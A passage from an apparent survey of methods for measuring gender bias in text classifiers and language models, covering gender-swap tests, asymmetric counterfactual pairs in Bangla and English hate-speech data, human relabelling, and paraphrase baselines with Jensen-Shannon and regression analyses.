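| Film reviews, 2023 | 16 | 41 | 6 |
| Bengali sentences, 2025 | 9 | 23 | 6 |

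The contest took place before BERT was released, and most of its systems favoured women. BERT was the only model in the 2019 test that favoured men, and every model in the last two tests is from the BERT family or closely related to it. Pretraining on large collections of general text may have shifted sentiment models towards favouring men, but the tests also differ in their sentences, languages and word lists, and the 101 models in the last two tests come from only nine pretrained ones. Only the 2019 study compared older models with BERT on the same sentences, and half of its result for BERT came from the word "spinster".

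For offensive language, the only result that measures which gender is flagged more often comes from Marcé and Poliak, whose classifiers flagged tweets slightly more often when the author's name was a man's. This doesn't show whether a classifier is harsher on comments about husbands or about wives.

The average shifts were larger in short template sentences than in film reviews. In "This girl is a pilot", the gendered word is one of five words, while a review gives the classifier many more words to use. The Bangla comments, which average about 20 words, fall between the two. Results from template sentences may therefore overstate the effect of gender on longer posts.

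Film-review shifts can also be roughly compared with mismatch rates, because the average unsigned shift equals the mismatch rate averaged over all thresholds. Averaged this way, the 63 film-review classifiers had mismatch rates of 0.16% to 1.72%. The Bangla classifiers for sentiment, toxicity and hate speech had rates of 4.5% to 7.5%, measured at a single threshold or with a fixed choice of labels. The differences of up to 0.49 points for tweets can't be compared with either set of rates, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in them. None of these studies tested sarcasm, so the Bangla sarcasm classifier's rate of 0.5% can't be compared with their results.

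## When a swap changes the correct label

A classifier should give both versions of a pair the same label only if both deserve it. Write y\*(x) for the correct label of a text x. Label invariance then means that

y\*(x) = y\*(x′)

for every pair in the test. With two possible labels, each mismatch then contains exactly one error. If the correct labels differ, a mismatch means that the classifier got both versions right or both wrong, and matching labels always include one error. If 3% of the pairs in a test deserve different labels, a perfect classifier will have a mismatch rate of 3%.

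Swapping gender leaves the correct label unchanged for a great many texts. "My husband never listens" is about as toxic as "My wife never listens" on any ordinary definition, and praise for an actress is still praise when "actress" becomes "actor". The label also stays the same for most first-hand reports of abuse. "My husband hit me last night" and "My wife hit me last night" both describe an assault and neither is toxic, so a classifier that flags either one has made a mistake.

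### The "crazy woman" pair

Joy and colleagues' hate-speech example is harder to judge. In their translation, the commenter calls the director of a drama "a crazy man" and asks "where do all these men come from". The classifier labelled this comment normal but labelled the swapped version, about a crazy woman and "all these women", abusive.

The argument for calling this bias is that both versions insult a director in the same way. The translation also omits the closing Bangla phrase "faltu sob", which dismisses the whole lot as worthless. If the comment is abusive when aimed at a woman, it is also abusive when aimed at a man, so the classifier missed the abuse in the original. Its training data may have contained "pagli", the feminine word for a crazy person, mostly in abusive comments.

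The case against rests on "all these women". The swapped comment goes from one director to women in general, and a reader could easily take it to mean that women have no business directing dramas. Hardly anyone would read the original as saying that about men. The Bangla supports this reading better than the translation does, because "lok", the word translated as "men", usually means "people" in this phrase. The dictionary pairs "lok" with "strilok", a word for a woman, so the swap turned a complaint about a type of person into one about women.

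If hate speech is an attack on people for belonging to a group, only the swapped version qualifies, and the classifier was right both times. If any insult counts as abuse, both versions qualify and the classifier missed one. The comments were labeled for hate speech, but the classifier's developers trained it to detect abuse, so neither definition is clearly right for this test. A better swap would change the director's gender and leave "lok" unchanged. If the classifier still flagged only the version about a woman, the evidence of bias would be much stronger.

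### Slurs, stereotypes and pregnancy

Some entries in the Bangla dictionary pair words that are not equivalent. One matches "maigya", which mocks a man as effeminate, with "magi", a vulgar word for a woman that is close to "whore". "Magi" is much harsher, so replacing "maigya" with it could turn a comment into hate speech. Another entry changes "sot", meaning honest, to "soti", which describes a chaste and faithful wife. Unless an annotator caught the error, a comment that a minister is honest would become a remark about a woman's sexual conduct.

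A stereotype can also make a swap change the correct label, even when the comment contains no offensive word. Under a news report of a rape, "What was she wearing?" blames the victim, while "What was he wearing?" sounds like a request for a description of the suspect. A moderator could reasonably remove the first comment and leave the second.

Comments about pregnancy pose a different problem. "She's pregnant again, someone should stop her" insults a woman for her choices. With "he" and "him", it becomes a joke about a man's weight or a jibe at a transgender man, depending on whom it is about. The swapped version has a correct label, but the original doesn't show what it is.

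Reports of abuse are harder to swap when they also make claims about society. *Ben-Misandry* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents a Bengali dataset for detecting hatred of men. Its rules exempt reports of a specific crime by a man and criticism of patriarchy as a system. The exemption for crimes works equally well for crimes by women, but the one for patriarchy has no real equivalent. The Bangla comment about men in jail blames patriarchy for putting them there. In the version that Joy and colleagues give as the correct swap, women are in jail because of a matriarchy. Bangladesh has no matriarchy, so the swap turns a serious claim, right or wrong, into something closer to a joke.

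### Asymmetric counterfactuals

Garg and colleagues call pairs that may deserve different labels asymmetric counterfactuals. Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult but do not use "straight" that way, so the first sentence is arguably more toxic. Other cases involve a stereotype about one group or an attack on an especially vulnerable group. A classifier that has to treat such a pair equally must either miss the insult or flag the harmless version, and missing the insult hurts the group it targets.

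Garg and colleagues leave such pairs out of their fairness condition, but they had no reliable way to identify them, because whether a swap changes the correct label depends on the task and the audience's culture. As a rough solution, they concentrated on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, for two reasons. First, if a comment is toxic only because it names one particular group, replacing that group with any of 49 others will usually make it harmless, so the correct label changes in nearly all of its pairs. If the original is a harmless comment about another group, only one or a few of the 49 substitutions will make it toxic. Second, people who use a stereotype usually aim it at the group it describes, so the toxic version is more likely to be the one that somebody actually wrote.

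The first reason does not apply to a test that swaps only male and female, because each text then has a single counterpart and an asymmetric pair is equally asymmetric from either side. The second reason still applies, so leaving out toxic originals should remove many asymmetric pairs, but it also removes the comments that matter most in a toxicity test. Some asymmetric pairs also remain. For example, Garg and colleagues point out that a non-toxic comment about "black power" may become toxic when it mentions "white power" instead.

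They also found some evidence of how much asymmetry matters. Their ordinary classifier's scores shifted by an average of 0.241 for short toxic comments and 0.140 for short non-toxic ones, as one would expect if more of the shifts in toxic comments were justified. They then trained a classifier to give nearly equal scores whichever group a comment mentioned. It missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterpart. In 20 other cases the new classifier was right and the old one wrong, and none of those comments had an asymmetric counterpart. The numbers are small and the researcher was not an independent judge, but about a third of the lost detections were comments in which the identity of the group mattered.

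### Filtering substitutions with a language model

A research group at the University of Southern California tried to detect asymmetric pairs automatically. The first version of the method is in Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, and a fuller test followed in Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*. The idea is that a sentence built on a stereotype sounds more natural with the stereotyped group in it than with any other. The method has four steps:

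1. Take a post that mentions a social group and replace the group's name with each of the others on a list of 77 terms.
2. Have GPT-2, an early language model, compute how likely each version is. It estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and the sum of the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of the sentence: log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀ … xᵢ₋₁).
3. Keep a substitution only if the new sentence is at least as likely as the original, so P(x′) ≥ P(x).
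4. Train the hate-speech classifier with a penalty for any difference between its raw scores for the original and for the versions that remain.

If a post about terrorism mentions Muslims, GPT-2 should assign a lower probability to most versions that name a different group. The method then drops those versions, so the classifier can still score them differently from the original.

The researchers tried the first three steps on about two million posts from Gab, a social network, that each mentioned one group. The original group ranked as the most likely candidate in 2.9% of posts and in the top tenth in 13.9%. With 64 alternatives per post, random ranking would give about 1.5% and 10%, so in most posts the context gave little indication of which group belonged there. For 500 posts in which the original ranked first, three annotators, who were also authors of the paper, tried to pick it out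 of four options and succeeded 74.88% of the time, against 25% by guessing. They also judged which of two substitutions better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and likelihood, which matters more here, and agreed with GPT-2 in 63.07% of cases, against 50% by guessing.

The 2021 paper then trained BERT classifiers on about 27,000 posts from Gab and 11,000 from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. F1 measures accuracy, counting both missed hate and false alarms, and 100 is the best score. The shifts are average differences in raw scores, which can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

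| Training data and method | F1 | Shift on neutral templates | Shift on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, no penalty | 73.3 | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| Gab, all substitutions in non-hateful posts | 70.0 | 1.98 | 0.76 |
| Gab, likelihood filter | 73.3 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Stormfront, no penalty | 78.5 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Stormfront, all substitutions in non-hateful posts | 77.6 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Stormfront, likelihood filter | 82.0 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

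The filter did better than the approach of Garg and colleagues on every measure in the table. On the neutral templates, where the group should make no difference, a smaller shift is clearly an improvement. The last column is harder to interpret. In their 2020 paper, the researchers expected a good classifier to have a larger shift on stereotypical sentences, since swapping the group changes their meaning. The shift for their own classifier, an older type trained on Stormfront, instead fell from 0.50 to 0.04 (there on a scale from 0 to 1). They explained this partly by saying that stereotypes are not always hateful. By 2021 they counted a smaller shift on such sentences as fairer. Either view could be right for a given sentence, but someone would have to label both versions to find out.

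The filter also has a weakness in swaps between two genders, because its result depends on which version the tester starts from. One version is nearly always more likely than the other, and the method keeps the pair if the tester starts from the less likely version but drops it if the tester starts from the more likely one. The 2021 paper quotes a Gab post that reads "Women. lie. about. rape." and reports that changing the group makes it less likely, so the method drops the swap to men. If the post had been about men, the swap to women would have made it more likely, and the method would have kept the pair and pushed the classifier to score both versions alike. But the two versions mean different things, since a statement that men lie about rape sounds like a comment on suspects who deny it.

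### Whether the rule should be the same for men and women

Even when the swapped words are exact equivalents, people disagree about whether the label should change. "Women are useless" and "Men are useless" express the same contempt, so a symmetric rule gives them the same label. A rule that weighs each group's history may treat the first as worse, because employers and officials long used that claim to keep women out of jobs and public life.

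Nipu and colleagues make a case for protecting men too. They argue that developers train Bengali moderation systems on hostility to women, so the systems cannot recognise nearly identical contempt, threats and stereotypes aimed at men. A rule that treats men and women alike is also easier to apply, because commenters can tell in advance what it forbids and moderators do not have to decide which group has suffered more.

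Their dataset also shows how much abuse of men differs from abuse of women. They say genuine hatred of men is rare in Bengali online, so they had GPT-4.1 write all 5,000 comments. Five of their six categories follow an existing scheme for misogyny or cover harmless comments. The sixth, which covers mocking men for showing emotion or dismissing their suffering, had no counterpart in that scheme. A comment that tells a man to stop crying is hurtful because men are expected not to cry. Swapping the gender removes that expectation, so label invariance can also fail when the original comment is about a man.

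Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed case for taking group differences into account in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They argue that the same words can harm some groups more than others, and that calling a Muslim a terrorist, for example, may be worse than calling a girl one. They found that 32 of 37 fairness tests for language models reward identical treatment of groups, although their review left out hate-speech detection. They suggest that such tests are common partly because changing the group and checking for a different output is easy to do on a large scale. They also warn that treating groups differently in the wrong context is itself unfair discrimination and can make group differences look fixed and legitimate.

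One of their arguments is that moderators seldom just choose between removing a post and leaving it up. More often they decide how far to escalate it and how much human attention it needs. That is a good reason to review some posts first, but a weaker reason to label them differently. A site could label both sentences about useless people toxic and still put the one about women higher in the queue. Under that policy, a change in score might be justified where a label mismatch would not be. Even a rule that treats both genders the same can give the original and swapped sentences different labels, because "magi" is harsher than "maigya" whatever one thinks about history.

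Language models may make this harder to notice. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models on questions such as which of two phrases was more harmful. Two models with nearly perfect results on older fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones, and instructions to avoid bias usually made models worse at recognising real differences between groups. According to *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), models often can recognise these differences but default to treating everyone equally because that is simpler. Across ten models and four sets of questions, they did better when they had to identify the relevant difference before deciding. A moderation model with the same habit would produce few mismatches, even if its policy required it to weigh group history.

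### Whether gender can change on its own

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the whole idea of changing gender while holding everything else fixed. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. A causal diagram of this case has boxes for sex, choice of department and admission, with arrows between them. To find the direct effect of sex on admission, the analyst changes the applicants' sex while holding the department fixed.

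This works only if each arrow can change without affecting the others, an assumption called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that this assumption fails for sex because the supposed effects of sex are part of what the category means. They compare it with being Catholic. A particular Catholic may reject the Pope's authority, but Catholicism without the Pope would be a different religion. Similarly, the idea that mathematics is for men is part of what being a man or a woman means in a society, and an analysis that sets it aside is no longer about sex as people know it. Drawing on this work, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) conclude in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that counterfactual tests of fairness may depend on an incoherent theory of categories such as race.

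Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the criticism to most interpretations of audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ in the applicant's apparent race or sex. A gender swap is much the same experiment with a classifier in place of the employer. "Wife" carries expectations about housework, obedience and sex that "husband" does not, and a hostile joke about wives may depend on those expectations, so there may be no equivalent joke about husbands.

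Garg and colleagues had already answered an earlier article by Kohler-Hausmann by pointing out that their test changes only words. That is a good answer as far as the measurement goes, because no theory of gender is needed to record that a classifier gives one label to the sentence with "wife" and another to the sentence with "husband". But it does not show that the labels should match. Deciding that requires knowing what the words mean to the people who read them, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that any judgement about discrimination requires this kind of knowledge.

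### Having people label both versions

The practical solution for an individual pair is to have people label both versions under a written policy. Different raters should see the two versions, or the same raters should see them some days apart, because people who see them side by side may feel they ought to be consistent. Several raters should label each version. If the majority labels match, the pair belongs in the mismatch count. If they differ, the tester should compare the classifier's label for each version with the raters' majority label for that version. Pairs on which the raters are split need a separate category.

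The closest large study is Dorner, Peychev and colleagues' *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022). They showed crowd workers both versions of a comment together and asked whether a moderation system should treat the two similarly. Nine workers judged each of the 720 pairs. A third of the pairs were swaps between male and female, and the rest were between Christian and Muslim or black and white.

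| How the researchers made the pair | Answers in favour of similar treatment | Pairs with a majority in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Model trained to change the group | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |

So for most pairs, most workers thought label invariance held. But even for the word list, about one answer in seven went against it, and a majority vote doesn't show these answers. In a later sample of 500 pairs from a larger pool, which also included swaps between different kinds of group, the majority favoured similar treatment for only 78.8% of pairs. For example, workers often objected when "boys" became "Hindus" in a mildly teasing comment, because naming the religion made it sound like mockery.

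One worker's judgment is not enough for difficult cases. Dorner and colleagues took 500 pairs that one worker had judged to deserve similar treatment and that their own prediction model was particularly unsure about, then asked two more workers about each pair. The majority disagreed with the first worker on 47% of them. The researchers also caution that their workers were mostly in the United States and were neither experts on hate speech nor the people most affected by it. If workers are themselves harsher on women, relabelling will make a biased classifier look correct.

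Instructing the language model that writes the swap to keep the label constant takes less work. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) does this in one of its prompts, which instructs the model to exchange group terms and change other words without changing the level of toxicity. The model then determines what counts as equally toxic, and the additional edits have the same drawback as other free rewrites.

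When mismatches are rare, even a small share of asymmetric pairs can account for many of them. For 2.5% of the word-list pairs of Dorner and colleagues, the majority of workers did not favour similar treatment. If the same share of the 10,034 Bangla hate-speech pairs deserved different labels, a perfect classifier would produce about 250 mismatches, nearly half of the 525 that Joy and colleagues counted. The true share could be lower or much higher, because the workers judged English text and the Bangla collection contains a far larger number of hateful comments. Having three raters read each text in all 1,316 mismatched pairs would take 7,896 readings, which is feasible for a small team. The raters should also read a sample of the pairs with matching labels, because any asymmetric pair among those contains an error that the mismatch count missed.

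## Separating gender from general sensitivity to wording

A classifier may label two gender-swapped versions of a comment differently for reasons other than gender, even when raters agree that both deserve the same label. If the original comment scores just below the classifier's threshold, almost any edit may change the label. Replacing "a few days" with "several days" might change it just as replacing "husband" with "wife" does. A tester therefore needs to know how often the label changes after edits that leave gender alone.

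Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, showed how easily harmless edits can affect sentiment classifiers. They changed a word or two in each of 872 sentences, looking for a version where replacing one more word with a synonym, such as "film" with "movie", changed the label. For a BERT classifier, they found such a version for 98.7% of the sentences. They were searching for the worst cases, so ordinary rewording changes labels far less often. In a sample of 100 of these cases, annotators judged that the synonym left the sentiment unchanged in only 71%.

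### Changing the names but keeping the genders

*Counter-GAP*, the 2023 pronoun test, controls for such effects. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues took passages from novels and stories that mention two men and two women and contain an ambiguous pronoun. In one, Tom tries to talk to Julia, who prefers Herbert, and "he" later tells Maria to mind her own business. The program has to work out that "he" is Tom.

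The researchers made three more versions of each passage. In one, Tom and Herbert exchange places, as do Julia and Maria, so every role keeps its gender. In the other two, the women take the men's roles and the men take the women's, and words such as "he" and "lady" change to match. The final test has 1,002 sets of four versions. They dropped any set in which the correct answer differed between versions, which also ensures label invariance.

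They then counted how often a program got one version right and another wrong. I(within) is the share of such inconsistent pairs among versions with the same genders, and I(across) is the share among versions with different genders. The measure of bias is

ΔI = I(across) − I(within)

| Model | Across genders | Within genders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 20.76% | 15.97% | 4.79 points |
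| BERT-large | 12.57% | 10.28% | 2.30 points |
| SpanBERT-base | 13.62% | 11.08% | 2.54 points |
| SpanBERT-large | 7.53% | 6.04% | 1.50 points |

All four differences are statistically significant, so the programs seem to react to gender. But without the control, the effect would have looked about five times as large. The remaining difference may still overstate the effect of gender, because the swap across genders changes pronouns and nouns as well as names. This makes it a bigger edit than the control, and a bigger edit may cause more inconsistency even if it has nothing to do with gender.

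### Repeating the swap in similar sentences

Zhang and colleagues averaged over quirks of wording. They trained a sentiment classifier and picked test sentences in which swapping a gendered word moved the score by less than 0.005. Only two sentences met this condition for "actor" and "actress". A language model then replaced up to three other words in each sentence with likely alternatives, which produced 141,780 variants, and the researchers repeated the swap in all of them.

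The classifier slightly favoured "actor" on average in the two original sentences, but favoured "actress" over the variants. The variants do not need to mean the same as the original, because each comparison is between two sentences that differ only in the gendered word. A shift that depends on a particular phrase will tend to cancel out over many variants, while a consistent preference will remain.

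The number of variants makes this result look more certain than it is, since all 141,780 come from two sentences. The method also doesn't show whether "actress" moves the score more than some other replacement for "actor" would.

### One edit changes several things

In *Compared to What?* (May 2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues describe the problem more generally. They argue that a gender swap is, in causal inference terms, a compound treatment, because it changes gender and other features of the wording, such as word length and frequency, at once.

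A tester can also change the gender in a text in many ways, such as changing a pronoun, a title or a first name, or adding the word "female". Gender has a single effect on the label only if all of these changes have the same effect. Causal researchers call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance, and it is unlikely to hold for a model that reacts to wording.

One way to deal with general sensitivity to wording is to ask a narrower question, such as what effect replacing only "husband" with "wife" has. Another is to test whether the effect is stable across many versions of the edit. Yang and colleagues instead estimate how much change rewording alone would produce, and check whether the gender swap produces more. They compare this baseline to giving some patients a placebo.

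### A paraphrase of the same size

Their main control is the paraphrase baseline, the mismatch rate under a harmless rewording that changes about as many words as the gender swap. For each text, they calculated the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that the swap changed, then told the language model GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original while changing the same share, to within half a percentage point. If the model missed that target in all 50 attempts, they generally used the closest attempt that did not change too much.

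For a medical test, researchers made 200 paraphrases to match gender edits, and 196 were within the permitted range. In one example, a patient writes that sneezing causes "a somewhat intense ache" in the arms. The gender swap changes one of the text's 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

The size of the edit affects how many answers change. When the researchers paraphrased 5% of the tokens in these descriptions, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. Comparing a gender swap with a much larger paraphrase would therefore understate the model's gender bias, and comparing it with a much smaller one would overstate it.

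### Measuring how far the output moves

A mismatch count ignores any change that leaves the label the same. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer. Let P be the probabilities for the original text, Q those for the edited text, and M the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)], summed over the possible answers k. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap.

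Suppose the probability of "toxic" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The label stays the same at a threshold of 0.5, but the divergence is 0.021. If the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the label changes, although the divergence is only 0.007. The measure gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1, where the same difference is a larger relative change.

Each original text x has a gender-swapped version x′ and a paraphrase x″, so the comparison can be made text by text:

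D = JSD(x, x′) − JSD(x, x″)

If the average of D is clearly above zero, the swap moves the model's output more than the paraphrase does. The researchers test this with a paired t-test, which compares the average with how much D varies between texts. For mismatch rates, they use a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of texts from the original sample, allowing repeats, and recalculate both rates. After at least 1,000 draws, the p-value is the share of draws in which the swap's rate was no higher than the paraphrase's.

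They also simulated effects of known size. The Jensen-Shannon divergence found moderate effects that the mismatch rate usually missed.

### Medical answers that change either way

The first comparison used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis.

| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
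| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The smaller model changed its diagnosis for about one patient in seven after a gender swap, but changing a few other words had almost the same effect. Without that comparison, in the second column, the gender-swap result would look like a serious gender bias. A smaller bias is still possible. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points either way, so the true difference between the effects of gender swaps and other wording changes could be as high as 3 points.

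The larger model changed half as many answers, but the evidence that it reacts to gender is stronger. Its excess was 1.4 points, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence was also significantly higher for the gender swap. Ranking the two models by mismatch rate would therefore mislead readers about which one has been shown to be sensitive to gender.

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a benchmark published in 2025 by Gourabathina and colleagues, who had concluded that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced doctors. The benchmark has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, needs to see someone in person, and needs a test or referral. The four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, make the patient sound uncertain, and add expressive language such as exclamations.

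This gave 120 comparisons with paraphrases across two Llama models and five measures. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all involving expressive language and the smaller model. None of the 60 comparisons for swapping or removing gender was significant.

With 100 patients, though, the test could easily miss a small effect. On questions about tests and referrals, the smaller model's answer was yes for 99% of the original descriptions, so a mismatch count had very little chance of detecting an effect. The mismatch rates for the gender swap and the paraphrase never differed by more than one percentage point, or one patient.

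Running the same text again is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. The researchers took ten answers to each version and found that the edit changed the answers more than repetition did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, including two gender swaps on the larger model, the edit's effect could not be distinguished from that of paraphrasing. Differences between the two statistical tests may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2, but rerunning the same text doesn't control for sensitivity to wording.

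To check that their method could find a real effect, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far more than after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not matter, had almost no effect. The gender check is very easy, so it shows that the method can detect an excess of 84 points, but not that it can detect an excess of one or two.

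### A consistent bias with few mismatches

A test on biographies gives better evidence that the method can find a small bias. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies and asked whether each subject was a professor or a nurse. The set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. For the larger model, Qwen3-32B, the gender swap changed the answer for about 31 more biographies than the paraphrase did, a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

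The researchers also used a regression to estimate the direction of the change:

c = β × d + error

Here c is the log-odds of "professor" after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "professor" to the probability of "nurse". The variable d is +1 if the swap made the subject a woman and −1 if it made the subject a man, so a negative β means that the model is less likely to predict "professor" for women. Because half of the swaps go in each direction, an effect of editing that lowers every score cancels out.

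The estimate of β was −0.485, which is not plausibly due to chance. A fall of that size in log-odds would lower a probability of 50% to 38%. But the model was usually very confident, and its log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of half a unit seldom changed the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, Qwen3-8B's excess mismatch rate was no longer significant, but its β was still about −0.55.

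Mismatch counts can therefore overstate or understate bias. A mismatch rate of 14.9% can be mostly noise, and an excess of only 0.7 points can accompany a consistent bias against labeling women as professors. Such a consistent bias would matter more in moderation if many comments scored near the threshold, because a small shift in scores would then change more labels.

### Equal mismatch rates can hide a direction

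Comparing the gender-swap rate only with the paraphrase rate can hide bias because it ignores the direction of the label changes. For example, a gender swap might change 100 labels in 1,000 pairs, with the female version getting the harsher label every time. If a paraphrase also changes 100 labels, but half become harsher and half milder, the excess over the paraphrase rate is zero even though the classifier is harsher on women. The Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't show direction either.

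*Compared to What?* also reran DiscrimEval, in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people in 70 scenarios, such as whether to approve a request. The researchers started with a white man aged 60 and changed one characteristic at a time. For the larger Llama model, the log-odds of "yes" rose by 0.33 on average when the man was changed to a woman and by 1.00 when he was changed from white to Black. But none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase on any of the five measures.

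But none of those measures shows which group benefits. Paraphrases could move the answers just as far while raising them in some scenarios and lowering them in others. To find out whether the increase for women is a consistent bias, a tester would have to compare its average with the average shift under paraphrasing, keeping the signs in both. The researchers note that their regression applies less directly here than to the biographies, but this simpler comparison would still be possible.

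### What a paraphrase rate would add to the Bangla test

The Bangla toxicity classifier changed its label in 528 of 7,057 gender-swapped pairs, or 7.48%. The same comments could also be paraphrased and run through the classifier. To match the gender swap, the paraphrases would change about two words in a typical comment.

If the paraphrases changed 3% of the labels, or 212 comments, the gender swap would have 316 more mismatches, a difference of about 4.5 percentage points. If 100 comments changed label under both edits, McNemar's test would compare the 428 that changed only under the swap with the 112 that changed only under the paraphrase, giving a statistic of 185. The swap would clearly have an effect beyond that of ordinary rewording.

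The cause could be something other than gender, such as religion, if a Hindu name was replaced with a Muslim one, or a real difference in how offensive the two versions are. It also wouldn't follow that gender caused exactly 316 mismatches, because a borderline comment's label may change under either edit for different reasons.

If the paraphrases changed 7.5% of the labels, or 529 comments, the 528 gender-swap mismatches would give no reason to think that the classifier is especially sensitive to gender, but their direction still might. Suppose the female version received the harsher label in 400 of them and the male version in 128. If half of the originals are about men and half about women, a general reaction to edited text should not favour either gender, so the split would need another explanation. If the split were even, there would be very little evidence of gender bias.

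A result between these two would be harder to judge. With the same overlap of 100 comments, a paraphrase rate below about 6.7% would be significantly lower than the swap's 7.48%. But at 6.7%, the swap's rate would be only about 0.8 points higher, which is a much smaller finding than 7.48%, even if both are statistically significant.

### Paraphrasing an insult

Yang and colleagues tested language models that answer prompts, and none of their tasks was hate-speech detection. A trained toxicity classifier may be more or less sensitive to rewording than these models. Most such classifiers are easier to test in one respect, because they give a score. A chatbot that gives only its answer cannot be tested with the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the regression.

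Writing the paraphrases is harder. The researchers acknowledge that a paraphrase can change the meaning, which raises the baseline and makes a real gender effect harder to detect. This is a particular problem with abusive comments, where replacing "idiot" with "silly" may make a toxic comment harmless. Raters should therefore check whether the correct label has changed for the paraphrases as well as for the gender swaps.

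A paraphrase that leaves every important word alone may instead set the baseline too low. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that they rely too heavily on words that name a group and do poorly when a text refers to the group in other terms. A gender swap changes words of this kind. If the paraphrase changes only "somewhat" to "fairly", a classifier's reaction to any new word for a person can look like a reaction to gender.

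A tester can reduce this problem by adding a control that changes the word for the person but keeps the gender. "Mother" could become "mum", or one woman's name could become another from the same community and generation. *Counter-GAP* uses a similar control. It would be especially useful for the Bangla pairs with names.

Paraphrases of online comments should also keep the original's spelling mistakes, because correcting them could push the label in a consistent direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos and informal spelling to texts that four language models checked for bias. In all 25 conditions, the changes led the models to label neutral texts as biased more often than to miss bias.

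### Other controls in later tests

In September 2026, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues published *Sense and Sensitivity*, a larger study of medical decisions with 7,356 judgements from doctors and 226,191 responses from five language models. They again concluded that the models were more sensitive than doctors to gender and tone. To exclude edits that might have changed the medical facts, they repeated the analysis on cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation before and after the edit. Averaged over the four edits, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the doctors' rose by 0.8.

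The doctors' stability in this analysis partly reflects how the researchers chose the cases. The comparison helps us judge whether a model should have changed its recommendation, but it cannot show that gender caused the change. In the full set of cases, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points under every type of edit to gender or tone. That looks more like general sensitivity to wording, and testing a matched paraphrase would help determine whether it is.

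Two other studies checked whether their methods could detect effects of realistic size. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models judge job applications, loan requests and emergency patients under names that suggested different races and genders. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. They then added artificial differences to the emergency rankings. They measured an added difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but their estimate for a difference of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the test could miss a small bias. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions.

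Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how strongly ten models preferred stereotyped sentences in eight languages. Rewording the English sentences moved a model's average score by about 0.008, nearly the same as the difference between English and Spanish (0.007) but less than the difference between English and Hindi (0.030). Kumar also added shifts of known size to the reworded results to see how often the test detected them. With about 360 sentences, it detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. The same check would show how small a gender effect a gender-swap test can detect.

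When an edit inserts a word, a tester can check for general sensitivity to wording by inserting an irrelevant word in the same place. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compared "White" and "Black" with "standing". Averaged over five models, "Black" changed the F1 score on a selection task by +0.102, "White" by +0.025 and "standing" by −0.008. Adding a modifier could not by itself explain the effect of "Black". A gender test could similarly compare "female lawyer" with "standing lawyer", though the odd phrasing may itself affect the result.

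The test closest to hate-speech moderation is Wang and Song's comparison of seven groups in the same sentences. A model that reacts to any change of group should make extra mistakes on all of them. But three of the four clear excesses in missed hate were for women, at 8.3 percentage points in Hy4 Preview, 4.4 in DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 in a third model. The fourth was 2.9 points for immigrants in Hy4 Preview.

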